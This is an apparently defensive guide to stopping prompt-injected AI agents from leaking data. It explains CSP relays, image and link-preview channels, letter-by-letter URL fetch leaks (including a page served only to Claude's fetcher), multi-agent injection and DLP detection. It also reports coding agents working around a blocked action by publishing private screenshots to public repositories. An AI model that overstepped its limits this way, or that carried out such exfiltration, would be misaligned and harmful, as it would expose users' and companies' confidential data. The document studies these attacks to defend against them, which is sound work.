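If an image gets past the sanitiser, the browser can still refuse to load it. A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules, sent by the web server with a page, that lists where the browser may load images, scripts and other content from. Microsoft used one to fix this kind of leak in Bing Chat in May 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger had reported the flaw to both Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI added its first protection that December.

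A strict content security policy (CSP) allows images only from the company's own server. Most companies also allow other sources, and in all four of the best-documented failures, attackers got data out through an allowed source.

In EchoLeak, that source was Microsoft Teams, which had a service that would fetch any address included in a request. The CSP allowed the browser to request the image from Teams, and Teams then fetched it from the attacker's server. The CSP had no effect on this second request because the browser didn't make it.

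Ravia prints Copilot's 2025 list of permitted image sources, which has nearly 30 entries. One entry covered every SharePoint site, and the researchers found a similar relay there, though it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another covered all of Bing, and a year later SearchLeak used Bing's image search, which fetches a picture from any address to analyse it. Closing the Teams route fixed the reported attack, but evidently nobody checked which other permitted sites would fetch an address on request, a review Varonis now recommends.

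ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce agents, needed no relay. The security vendor Noma planted instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and the agent followed them when an employee asked about the enquiry. Salesforce's content security policy (CSP) still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, and Willison notes that the customer data then appeared in their server's logs.

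Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also took back the expired domain. The list limits what the agent may write before the browser is involved, whereas the CSP was a last check on what the browser may load.

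The new list can fail in the same way as the old one if customers fill it carelessly. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Salesforce advised customers to add any outside address their agents need, such as Google Forms for feedback forms. A few months later, PromptArmor used Google Forms to get email out of Superhuman, whose CSP permitted images from the domain that hosts the forms. When the browser tried to load an image, it filled in the attacker's form.

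In PromptArmor's test, one AI answer leaked the full text of several emails, and another leaked parts of more than 40. The user had asked for a summary of recent mail and hadn't opened the malicious message.

Superhuman disabled its vulnerable features before it released a fix, an order worth copying. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman switched off the features on Monday and released a first proper fix on Tuesday. Over the following weeks it fixed other products, including Superhuman Go, an assistant that would load images from any domain. PromptArmor reported more findings on 5 January, and Superhuman had released further fixes by 11 January. Disabling a feature is crude, but it stopped the leak while the engineers looked for other problems.

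The company should therefore review each domain in its CSP and remove it if the company can't identify the current owner, if a stranger can store data there, or if the site will fetch an address that a visitor supplies. It should also check renewal dates, because a domain that is safe when an engineer adds it can belong to someone else two years later. The company should check its own image server in the same way. PromptArmor warned Notion that an image server would defeat the CSP if it forwarded requests to other sites.

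Reddy and Gujral chart which defences would have stopped EchoLeak. They judge that address allowlists, a strict CSP, a signed media proxy and human review would have stopped the automatic leak, but that neither separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt nor scanning outgoing data would have been enough. The ranking is plausible, since the first three defences control the request itself. However, it rests on argument rather than measurement. Reddy and Gujral describe some entries as results of "our tests", but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments. A strict CSP would have stopped EchoLeak only if it had not allowed requests to Teams.

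A restriction on image sources doesn't stop anyone from clicking a link, and it may not apply in a phone or desktop app that displays answers without a browser. Rehberger found that OpenAI's early protection was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS. Each app that displays the agent's output needs its own test.

### Previews, and messages an agent sends to its own user

A company whose agent posts to a messaging app should turn off link previews for the agent's messages. Apps that post to Slack can do this with two settings, one for links and one for media (Willison, 2024). The personal assistant OpenClaw left previews on by default when people used it through Telegram. PromptArmor gives a one-line change to OpenClaw's settings file that turns them off. It also runs a public test page that records whether a given combination of agent and app requests a preview. Few apps let people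 turn off previews for a single channel, so PromptArmor wants app makers to add that option.

Email can load remote images too, which caused a leak in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks. Cowork asked for approval before it sent a message to someone else, but not before it sent one to its own user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (published in May 2026) shows that a message to the user can leak data to an attacker, even if the user is allowed to see that data. A hijacked agent sent the user a message with remote images in it, and when the user opened the message in Teams or Outlook, the image requests carried data to the attacker.

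The data consisted of download links that work for anyone who has them, so the attacker could fetch whole files. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. PromptArmor treats it as a risk in the product's design and suggests blocking file downloads from SharePoint as a workaround, but this also stops employees from printing those files or opening them in Word. A better fix would be for Cowork to strip remote images from every message the agent writes, regardless of recipient. The support agent's harness should also strip them from internal ticket notes.

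### Checking an address before the agent opens it

Agents also open web pages themselves, and there the harness or the model provider can check each address before making the request.

A list of trusted sites is the obvious check, but it is easy to get wrong. Claude Code once tested only whether an address began with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a longer domain that started with the same characters. Version 1.0.111 fixed this, according to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also warns about lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "a" in place of a Latin one. The check has to extract the full site name and compare all of it with the list.

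OpenAI argues that even a well-built list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site may redirect the request to an attacker's site. A strict list also blocks many harmless pages, and users who see constant warnings learn to click through them. This argument is convincing for a general assistant like ChatGPT, whose users may want any page on the web, but much less so for the support agent, which needs only a few sites.

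OpenAI instead checks the exact address an agent wants to open against an index of public web addresses. A crawler builds the index by visiting public web pages, and it has no access to anyone's conversations. If the address is already in the index, ChatGPT opens it automatically. An address with a customer's bank details at the end almost certainly isn't in the index, because nobody had a reason to publish it. In that case, ChatGPT either has the agent try another site or warns the user and asks them to decide. According to OpenAI, the same mechanism covers browsing in Atlas, its web browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

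OpenAI claims only that the check keeps the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and it won't stop a site from deceiving the user or giving the model harmful instructions. Some users will also approve the fallback warning without reading it, a weakness OpenAI sees in site lists too, though this warning presumably appears less often.

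Anthropic's fetching tool lets Claude open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. If an attacker tricks Claude into adding private data to the end of an address, the request fails. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, and developers can limit the number of fetches or restrict them to certain domains. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

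In July 2026, Ayush Paul found that Claude could leak data without constructing a URL, because its fetching tool could still follow links on pages it had fetched. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for spelling out the user's name by following them (Willison, 2026). Each page offered the next set of links, and the site's log recorded the name one letter at a time. The site showed this version only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so a person who checked the page would probably have found nothing wrong.

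Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. Blocking those links makes Claude somewhat less useful for exploring a website, although it can still find pages through search.

ChatGPT had a similar gap. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes ZombieAgent, an attack documented by the security firm Radware. An email supplied ready-made addresses, each ending in a single letter or digit. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from building addresses out of private data but had not restricted single characters. OpenAI then limited which links from emails ChatGPT may open, and one of the tests is whether a link is in the public index.

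### How much 26 links can reveal

A rule against constructed addresses makes leaks slower, and the amount that still gets through is easy to calculate. If an agent chooses one of N links and all the choices are equally likely, the choice reveals log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. For 26 links:

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

An agent that chooses k times from N links reveals up to k × log₂ N bits. Eight choices from 26 links give 37.6 bits, enough to spell any eight-letter name. An attacker can also prepare more links, each standing for a whole word or a group of digits.

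| What the attacker wants | Bits | Fetches with 26 links | Fetches with 1,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random six-digit login code | 19.9 | 5 | 2 |
| Any eight-letter name | 37.6 | 8 | 4 |
| A random 40-character key from a set of 64 characters | 240 | 52 | 25 |

Real names take fewer fetches than this, because most combinations of eight letters aren't names. Even a single link reveals something, since the agent can either open it or not.

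Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) reproduced the method in August with a grid of 26 letter links and a test agent that had a user's name in its memory. Tencent had configured the agent to follow instructions on web pages, which made it an unusually easy target. The test confirms that the method works but doesn't measure how often it would succeed against a product with sensible instructions.

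Limiting the number of fetches helps most with long secrets. With a limit of five fetches and 26 links to choose from, an attacker gets about 23.5 bits per request, which is far too few for a key but just enough for a login code. Anthropic's tool has no default limit, so developers have to set one.

OpenAI's index rules out links that an attacker generates on the spot, but not pages the attacker published earlier. Embrace The Red points out that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests that an agent either not request the same address twice in a session or reuse a saved copy of the page, so that an attacker can't use one page for both n's in "Anna". But the attacker can get around this with modest extra work by publishing a separate set of 26 pages for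 each position, which comes to 208 pages for an eight-letter name.

When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Willison noticed that it accepts any web address in a user message, and that developers often paste untrusted text into those messages. This is the most important detail for the support agent, because its harness may well paste in customers' emails. If it does, a hostile customer could put 26 links in an email, and the July fix wouldn't apply because the links didn't come from a fetched page.

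The company can avoid the problem by having the harness open the customer's link to the bank's page before it looks up the customer's record. The harness picks the link by a fixed rule, such as taking the first one in the email, and the separate model call, which has no customer data, then reads the page. Whoever runs the server, whether the bank or an attacker, can see that someone opened the link and when. They can't learn anything about the record from the choice of link, because the record wasn't used to choose it.

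## Limiting what tools and integrations may send

With outside images and most web addresses blocked, the support agent still has to update tickets and email customers, and both send data out. The company therefore needs rules about which data may go to whom. It can set a fixed permission for each tool or restrict what a session may do after reading private data. A third option, labeling each piece of data and checking the label at every send, prevents the most leaks but takes the most work.

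### A permission for each tool

A fixed permission sets in advance whether the agent may use a tool. For example, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor can run read-only tools by itself but needs the user's approval for any others. The harness enforces these permissions, so nothing the model writes can override them.

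The support agent never needs to export the customer list or create users, so the harness shouldn't include those tools. For an agent with such a narrow job, leaving them out probably gives most of the protection for little effort.

A fixed permission covers only one call at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An injected instruction in a vendor's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the auditor's report. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the transfer passes every check.

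### A rule for the whole session

The harness can catch some of these cases by tracking what the agent has read in a session. After the agent reads private data, the harness blocks writes to any destination that outsiders can see. It can also block all consequential actions after the agent reads untrusted text. This requires only two yes-or-no flags.

The second rule greatly reduces how many ordinary tasks an agent can complete. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, to test an agent with one label for its whole conversation. The rules reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 75% to 37% in office work and from 93% to 20% in Slack. Only the travel tasks avoided such a drop, because many travel tools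 could still run in an untrusted session as long as no private data leaked.

The support agent would do even worse, because every session starts with an email from outside the company. The second rule would stop it before it wrote any notes. The first rule is still useful on its own, because the harness can switch off the page fetcher for the rest of the session once it has looked up the customer's record.

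### Following one customer's record

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a system called FIDES that labels the data instead of the session. One part of the label lists who may read the data, and the other marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the agent makes something new (z) from two pieces of data (x and y), only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

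The result is trusted only if both sources are. The harness allows a send if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Suppose the customer with the failed invoice export also asks the company to copy the explanation to her accountant, and gives an address.

| Step | Readers or recipients | Trusted? | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her email arrives | Readers: customer, support staff | No | Stores and labels it |
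| The agent fetches the bank's page | Readers: anyone | No | Stores and labels it |
| The query service returns her record | Readers: customer, support staff | Yes, except text she typed herself | Stores and labels it |
| A separate model writes an explanation from all three | Readers: customer, support staff | No | Gives it the combined label |
| The agent adds it to the ticket as an internal note | Recipients: support staff | – | Allows it |
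| The agent emails it to the address on the account | Recipient: customer | – | Allows it |
| The agent emails it to the accountant's address | Recipient: unknown | – | Refuses it |

The harness blocks the last send whether or not the email is an attack. Rewording or encoding the explanation doesn't help an attacker, because anything the agent makes from the record can go only to people allowed to read the record. A DLP filter that looks for account numbers can miss them when they are disguised.

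The refusal is a mistake if the accountant is real, and the explanation might not contain anything private. Labels err toward being too strict because the harness has no way to detect which parts of the input the model used. They can also be wrong when they are first assigned. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but someone may have shared it more widely. The support agent's company would have to write its own rules for who may read each row of its database.

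### FIDES and CaMeL

If the planning model reads an untrusted email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the session rule applies again. FIDES avoids this with Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. One model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses the same pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a complete Python program from them. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. Injected text can change the contents of a variable or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it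 can't add a new step.

FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores it and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can have the quarantined model answer a question about the text by choosing from a fixed list. For the support agent, the question might be whether an email concerns an export, a bill or something else. An attacker can influence the answer, but a choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits, too little for an instruction. The planner can also open the full text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

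*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the single session label and 84% with no protection. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the single label grew from 8 percentage points to 16. The CaMeL and FIDES figures don't show which design is better, because each team chose its own policies.

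No attack succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, although 21 did with them off. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Costa and colleagues used one standard attack and their policies forbade the actions it was designed to cause. The more important claim is that the harness enforces the policies however persuasive the injected text is.

FIDES doesn't stop leaks through the agent's choices. Suppose the agent emails a supplier "please call us" only when a customer's account is overdue. The words aren't private, so the harness allows the email, but a supplier who knows the rule learns that the account is overdue. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms that labels that follow data but not a program's branches aren't enough for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by labeling the branches as well.

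Both designs also rely on the planning model itself being trustworthy. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied models that an attacker had secretly trained to leak data through tools. Prompt-injection detectors, content filters and rerankers (which sort search results by relevance) failed to stop the attack. Zhang and Pei note that a strict allowlist of connectors reduces the exposure.

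### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, built a successor to FIDES called Prudentia. It gives its planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid steps that the harness would refuse. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. This is a fairer comparison than the 2025 one, because an unprotected agent that handles private data usually needs someone to approve its actions.

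Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, since the planner normally has to see the screen to choose its next click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote all the likely branches of its plan in advance. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but it was still vulnerable to false information, such as an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement.

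These designs seem to hurt performance less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion on one benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Other tests are less encouraging. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% on newly written cases but scored only 27.5% for utility. Another defence let 7.5% of attacks through but scored 90% for utility. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) found that a control modelled on CaMeL did not clearly reduce successful attacks. That version only checked shell commands and left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result is mostly evidence that partial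 copies of CaMeL may not work.

The support agent can avoid much of this drop in completed tasks because its work is repetitive. An engineer can write the plan once, as an ordinary program that reads the email, looks up the record and drafts a reply, and use models only for the steps that involve reading or writing text. This doesn't work for a general office assistant, where the drop may well be too large.

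### When to ask a person

The question about the accountant's address is a good one to refer to a person because it doesn't come up often, no rule can settle it, and an employee can phone the customer to check.

Most approval prompts are much more routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. In a study by Anthropic, according to Hightower (2026), people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic classifier behind auto mode caught 89%. The blog Hyrax adds that people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and Rehberger reported an attack that usually got past it. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people tire of reviewing prompts.

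Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are surely about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans instead of approving them by reflex. Having users approve a plan once is therefore probably better than having them approve each command in it.

The information in an approval prompt also affects how many unsafe requests people approve. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 43% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it added the user's original restriction and a full log. The rate fell to 24% when the prompt also stated the combined consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

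The last improvement could be due to chance, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Even the best prompt let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a company shouldn't rely on approval alone.

Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 involved actions that users had let the agent take without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" button gradually widens the agent's access. Saved approvals can also contain secrets.

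The harness should therefore apply the rules itself and ask a person only about cases the rules can't settle. Prudentia reduces the questions further by letting the user vouch for a source. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user misjudges the email, the agent may carry out all ten tasks without asking again.

### Private screenshots in public repositories

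*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that when the harness refuses an action, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. This can cause a leak even without an attacker. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots of internal software from 343 organisations in over 900 public code repositories, a leak it named PixelLeak.

According to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, each case that Glow investigated began with a developer asking a coding agent to prove that a visual change had worked. People can attach a screenshot to a proposed change in GitHub's web interface, but the command-line tools that agents use couldn't do this for private repositories, so the agents put the images in a public repository and linked to them. One agent wrote in its log that it had created a new public repository because GitHub couldn't display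 images from the private one.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that 93% of cases involved repositories under developers' own usernames. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the security team missed screenshots that included a utility company's billing records because they were in a developer's personal account. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. In another case, the workaround became part of a skill, a set of reusable instructions for agents, and many agents began using it for every development ticket.

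A rule that barred any session from writing to a public repository after reading a private one would have prevented this. Blocking unknown network addresses wouldn't have, since the agents needed GitHub for their work. The company should also give the agent its own credential, limited to the company's repositories, so that it can't publish through a developer's personal account.

Glow recommends checking employees' personal accounts and vetting the tools and skills that agents use. Both are sensible, but reviewers still need to see the screenshots, so the company should provide a private image store that agents can use from the command line. Otherwise, developers and agents will keep finding workarounds.

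### Agents that pass requests to one another

ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for support tickets, lets its AI agents find each other and share work. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had found a way to use this feature to steal data. He put an instruction in a ticket, and the agent that read it got other agents to do what it couldn't do itself, such as reading customer records and sending email. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* explains that the agents had the permissions of whoever triggered them, often an administrator.

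ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves. ServiceNow is right that nothing malfunctioned, and cooperation between agents is much of what it sells. But Costello's position is more convincing, because anyone who can file a ticket can exploit this default and many customers probably don't know the feature is on.

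AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, advises customers to supervise their actions and separate agents that have different duties. Costello told AdExchanger that the only real fix is for a person to approve the steps, which would defeat much of the purpose of automation.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. They connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents handled the text safely as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted its summary into a request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

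The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. In 949 attack runs on each of five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests included no rules about who may receive data. Multi-CaMeL keeps labels attached when data moves between agents, so a company could add the readers rule from FIDES as a second barrier.

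### Safe decisions that add up to a leak

A single agent can have the same problem between the stages of an automated pipeline. In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which he had tested in pipelines where nobody checks each step. In Anthropic's pipeline, two decisions that were each reasonable by themselves together exposed secrets. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the output by default, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*.

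In Google's case, the harness failed to enforce a restriction when it ran the command. In OpenAI's, a later stage trusted files that an earlier stage could change. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic released several patches, and Google changed which content its agent trusts when no person is present. OpenAI strengthened its own pipelines and stated in its documentation that the instruction file involved is untrusted.

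Meged argues that vendors need to redesign their harnesses instead of fixing one flaw at a time. Each time Anthropic patched a flaw, he found another route. The last one needed no outbound connection and left nothing in the logs. He wants the harness to recheck that data is safe at each later stage that uses it, because a harmless command can still leak a secret if its output becomes public.

Patches do stop a known attack quickly and rarely break anything, and Meged himself says that Anthropic's weren't inadequate. A redesign can leave a system completing far fewer tasks, as the tests of FIDES and CaMeL found, and it can have gaps of its own. Novee also builds AI agents for security testing, so it benefits when people doubt vendors' fixes. Still, one researcher got past a series of fixes in the same pipeline, which is strong evidence that patching alone wasn't working there. A company should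 install the patches immediately and redesign any pipeline that both holds secrets and reads text from strangers.

Meged suggests starting with every place where a later stage with different permissions uses the agent's output. The support agent's internal ticket note is one such place. The harness allows the note because only support staff can read it, but the ticketing system may later copy it into a public reply or another company's tracker, where the label no longer applies. The company should turn off automatic copying or, before the note leaves the ticket, check again who will be able to read it.

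## Detecting sensitive data in prompts and outputs

The labels that FIDES attaches to data stop working once the text leaves the harness, for example when an employee pastes an invoice into a chat. Most DLP checks examine the text itself, so they can catch leaks that the earlier controls let through, but every detection method misses some sensitive text.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest DLP filter searches for text with a known format, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. Order numbers can have the same format, so the filter also runs a checksum, which for cards is the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A valid card number gives a multiple of 10 (the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30). One random number in ten also passes, so the checksum removes about 90%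 of the false alarms that order numbers cause.

Many identifiers have no checksum, so the filter looks for a nearby word such as "passport" and misses a passport number sent on its own. Checksum tests also discard some real leaks, such as a card number with a typing error or with half its digits hidden.

Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft originally developed, combines patterns with a trained model that recognises names. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), it scores a pattern match at 1.0 if the checksum is valid and 0.85 otherwise. These scores aren't probabilities, so setting the threshold at 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the alarms will be right. It discards every pattern match without a valid checksum.

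Text full of numbers is especially hard for detectors. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio found about 75% of the personal data in tutoring conversations, but only about a quarter of its flags were correct. The company with the support agent should expect similar results because it sells accounting software.

### Matching the company's own records

A company can also search for its own data. It converts every customer's account number into a hash, a short value that is hard to reverse, and gives the filter the list of hashes. The filter hashes each number in an outgoing message and checks whether the result is in the list, so it doesn't need a readable copy of the customer database. The hash should include a secret key, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and without the key a thief could hash them all within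 a minute or so.

Exact matching against a list of known sensitive values rarely flags harmless text if the numbers are long enough. For names, it should require two fields from the same record to match, since a surname like "Smith" appears in a lot of harmless text. Exact matching misses misspelled values and records newer than the list. It also misses values with added spaces or hyphens unless the filter removes them first.

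For the support agent, exact matching has a large advantage over patterns if the list also stores which customer each account number belongs to. The harness can then compare that customer with the recipient and detect when a reply contains someone else's number. A pattern can only detect that the reply contains an account number, which may be proper.

Contracts and source code need a different method, called document fingerprinting. The filter hashes every overlapping run of, say, eight words in a protected document and counts how many of those runs appear in an outgoing message. A 500-word document has 493 runs. Changing one word alters at most eight of them, so the filter can still detect a lightly edited copy, but changing every eighth word alters them all.

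With sensitivity labels, software doesn't have to recognise sensitive text. Someone marks a file or email "Confidential", and the software does not process anything with that mark. The label is lost when someone copies the text into an unmarked message, and files that nobody labelled are not protected.

Controls often cover less than their names suggest. Microsoft documents a DLP rule that keeps labelled files and emails out of Copilot's answers, but the rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files stored outside SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business. A separate rule, still in preview, checks the typed text of prompts for data such as card numbers but doesn't check uploaded files.

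### Confidential emails in Copilot

In early 2026 this label rule failed, and Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even where a company had a DLP policy to prevent it. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Customers noticed the fault before Microsoft did, first reporting it on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft logged it on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. On 19 February, the fix had still not reached all affected customers.

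The control had therefore failed for at least 13 days before Microsoft logged the problem, and for about four weeks in the slowest cases. The true period could be longer, because The Stack couldn't establish whether 21 January was when the rule broke or when someone first complained. TechInformed reports that the public incident notices omit when the defect appeared and how many organisations it affected.

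Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, which is plausible because the user had written the emails. But companies use the rule to keep certain text away from the AI system altogether, and it failed to do that for those emails.

The fault was also easy to miss. An expert writing for Office365ITPros learned from a reader's comment that his own organisation was affected. A broken filter raises no alarms, but a working filter also raises none when there is nothing to block. He later tested the repaired rule by sending himself a labelled message about an invented project and asking Copilot about it. A company could run that test daily in every folder.

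### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

Names, addresses and medical details have no fixed format. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise them in context. A language-model judge is a general model prompted to find personal data. It is more flexible than a classifier but slower and more expensive.

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared these methods on 560 short, messy texts with missing punctuation, typos, abbreviations or mixed languages. It used Presidio for the combination of patterns and a classifier, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, as the judge. Their recall was as follows.

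| Type of data | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| US social security number | 100% | 92% |
| Email address | 95% | 94% |
| Person's name | 95% | 78% |
| Phone number | 76% | 100% |
| Card number | 70% | 54% |
| Location | 46% | 47% |

Some of these figures are probably too pessimistic. The towns had computer-generated names, like "Kellieborough", that no model had seen before. Many of the card numbers Qwen missed were mislabeled as social security numbers, and a filter that masks both would still have hidden them. However, 14 of Qwen's 560 replies were in a broken format that the software couldn't read. The harness should treat such a reply as a failed check and hold the message.

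Larger models are better at detecting the most sensitive data. In *REDACT* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77% of the highly sensitive items, while Presidio found 7%. Deciding which items counted as highly sensitive was difficult, and those labels scored lowest in the benchmark's quality checks, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free classifier that detects personal data in text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 datasets. On English customer-support text, it caught 84% of the personal data, but 54% of its flags were wrong. A flag counted as wrong if it was off by even one character, so the filter is more useful than that number suggests. Uppala also found that a smaller model scored higher than the filter after training on about 100 labelled support messages in French, German or Spanish.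 This is encouraging for companies that can label their own support tickets, although the smaller model got credit for partial overlaps while OpenAI's needed exact matches.

A vendor's recall figure depends heavily on what the vendor counts as sensitive. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from Cisco, which sells AI security products. On one public dataset, the same detector output had 92% recall for social security numbers under Cisco's labels and 24% under the original labels. Cisco had removed labels from numbers that appeared without any text identifying them, such as a passport number in a sentence that never mentions a passport. In a sample of cases where the labels differed this way, the judgments of two outside models matched Cisco's labels about 70% of the time, so the original labels were often poor, but the other 30%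 could be real misses.

Recall can also vary by language. For three kinds of number, Cisco's detector found every English example on which both sets of labels agreed, but only about 65% of such examples in Hindi and Telugu. A buyer should ask for recall figures in the languages its customers write in, and preferably measure recall on its own messages.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when sensitive messages are rare. Suppose a company checks 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are sensitive, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 950 of the sensitive messages. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are right, or 8.7%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a sensitive share p:

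share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For half the alarms to be correct, f must be about as small as rp, which is roughly 0.1% here. Reviewing 10,940 alarms at one minute each takes 182 hours.

The company can raise the detector's threshold, run a second check on each alarm, or inspect only messages from sessions that opened a customer record. In the table, we assume that the higher threshold lowers recall to 85%, and that the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. We also assume that 50,000 messages come from sessions that opened a customer record, including 900 of the sensitive ones.

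| Design | True alarms | False alarms | Share right | Sensitive messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 50 |
| Threshold raised to a 0.1% false-positive rate | 850 | 999 | 46% | 150 |
| Second check on every alarm | 855 | 500 | 63% | 145 |
| Only sessions that opened a customer record | 855 | 491 | 64% | 145 |

Each change saves a great deal of work but leaves about 100 more sensitive messages undetected. Narrowing the scope is the easiest, because the harness already tracks which sessions opened a record. The second check may do worse than the table suggests, since detectors often misclassify the same messages.

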